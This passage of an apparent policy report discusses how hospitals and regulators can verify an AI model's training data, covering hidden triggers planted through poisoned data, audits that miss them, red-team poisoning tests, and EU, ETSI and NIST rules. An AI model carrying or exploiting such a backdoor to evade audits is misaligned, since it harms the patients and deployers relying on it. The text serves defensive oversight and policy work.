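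The disagreement is about the fourth reason, low interpretability. For Donaghy and colleagues, the problem is that users don't know the inputs. Zingg and colleagues reply, in effect, that even complete knowledge of the inputs would leave users guessing, because nobody can reliably predict from a training set what the model will do. The evidence so far favours Zingg and colleagues, since simulated audits never caught poison that was in the declared data. But those audits checked only whether the training followed the declaration, and did not look for triggers in the documents.

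Researchers could narrow the dispute by training a replayable model with a trigger hidden in its declared data, publishing everything, and challenging outsiders to find the trigger. If outsiders usually found it, full auditability would provide most of the assurance Gensyn hopes for, but if they usually failed, it would mainly protect against developers who lie about their data.

### Duties to document and duties to verify

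Existing rules mostly require developers to document their models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. It exempts many open-source models from the documentation requirement, but not from the summary. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that this exemption encourages openness, but warn that open models may receive less scrutiny as a result. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them. None of these rules requires anyone to prove that the summary describes the data used to train the weights.

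ETSI, a European standards body, comes closer to verification in its 2025 baseline security specification for AI. It tells developers to release hashes of model components, which supports the identity claim, and tells organisations that adopt a released model to rerun evaluations on it. Those evaluations produce evidence about the model's behaviour, but only on the inputs the evaluators think to try.

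The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still settling the vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. Its draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies them by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and describes mitigations. The draft is meant to inform later standards and practice guides, and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). It imposes no duties on developers or buyers. In June, NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026). For the hospitals, that would mean repeating their tests for as long as they use the assistant.

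Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, have proposed stronger measures. They want NIST to create voluntary standards with three levels of protection, which government buyers could use as benchmarks. The lowest level would defend against criminal groups and insiders with about ten people and up to $1 million. The highest would defend against a state that can spend nearly $1 billion and assign 1,000 people for several years.

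They also want the US government to pay experts to test AI companies by attacking them. Intelligence teams would try to break into the companies' systems, while private security firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, the tests could become compulsory for leading developers with large federal contracts. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to requiring verification, although the detailed results would be secret.

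A hospital network would benefit only indirectly from Banerjee and Aarne's proposals. They apply only to the most advanced models and exempt developers with much smaller budgets, so the makers of Snowball and Open-1B would probably not be covered. The proposed centre for sharing information about attacks would include leading developers, data-centre operators and security agencies, so a hospital that discovered a trigger would need another way to warn other users of the same base model. A hospital could more easily copy their suggestion that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another.

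Forethought's January 2026 research note sorts AI companies by how much they do to protect their own models. Under Plan A, a company stops anyone from swapping its deployed model, audits the finished model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data. Plan B drops the data record, and Plan C keeps only the audits. The note's guess is that the leading companies are at Plan C. The hospitals can prevent swaps and run audits themselves because they hold the weights, but only the developer can make the data record, and only during training.

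A contract could give the network some of the rights that the rules do not. It could require the contractor to make its training run reproducible and let a second firm repeat it. If the base model has a supplier that can sign a contract, it could also require the supplier to provide a signed hash and report any poisoned data discovered later. The network can quarantine a base model that arrives without adequate evidence, as Tan and colleagues propose.

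A regulator has more power to demand evidence, but has to demand it early. Zingg and colleagues imagine a government auditor who inspects a model's weights, data and code before approving it for public use. Unless the auditor can link the weights to the data and code, parts of the audit may concern data or code the developer never used, and the approval could give the public unwarranted confidence. A developer cannot add step-by-step hashes or missing checkpoints after a run finishes, so a rule requiring replayable training would have to apply before training starts.
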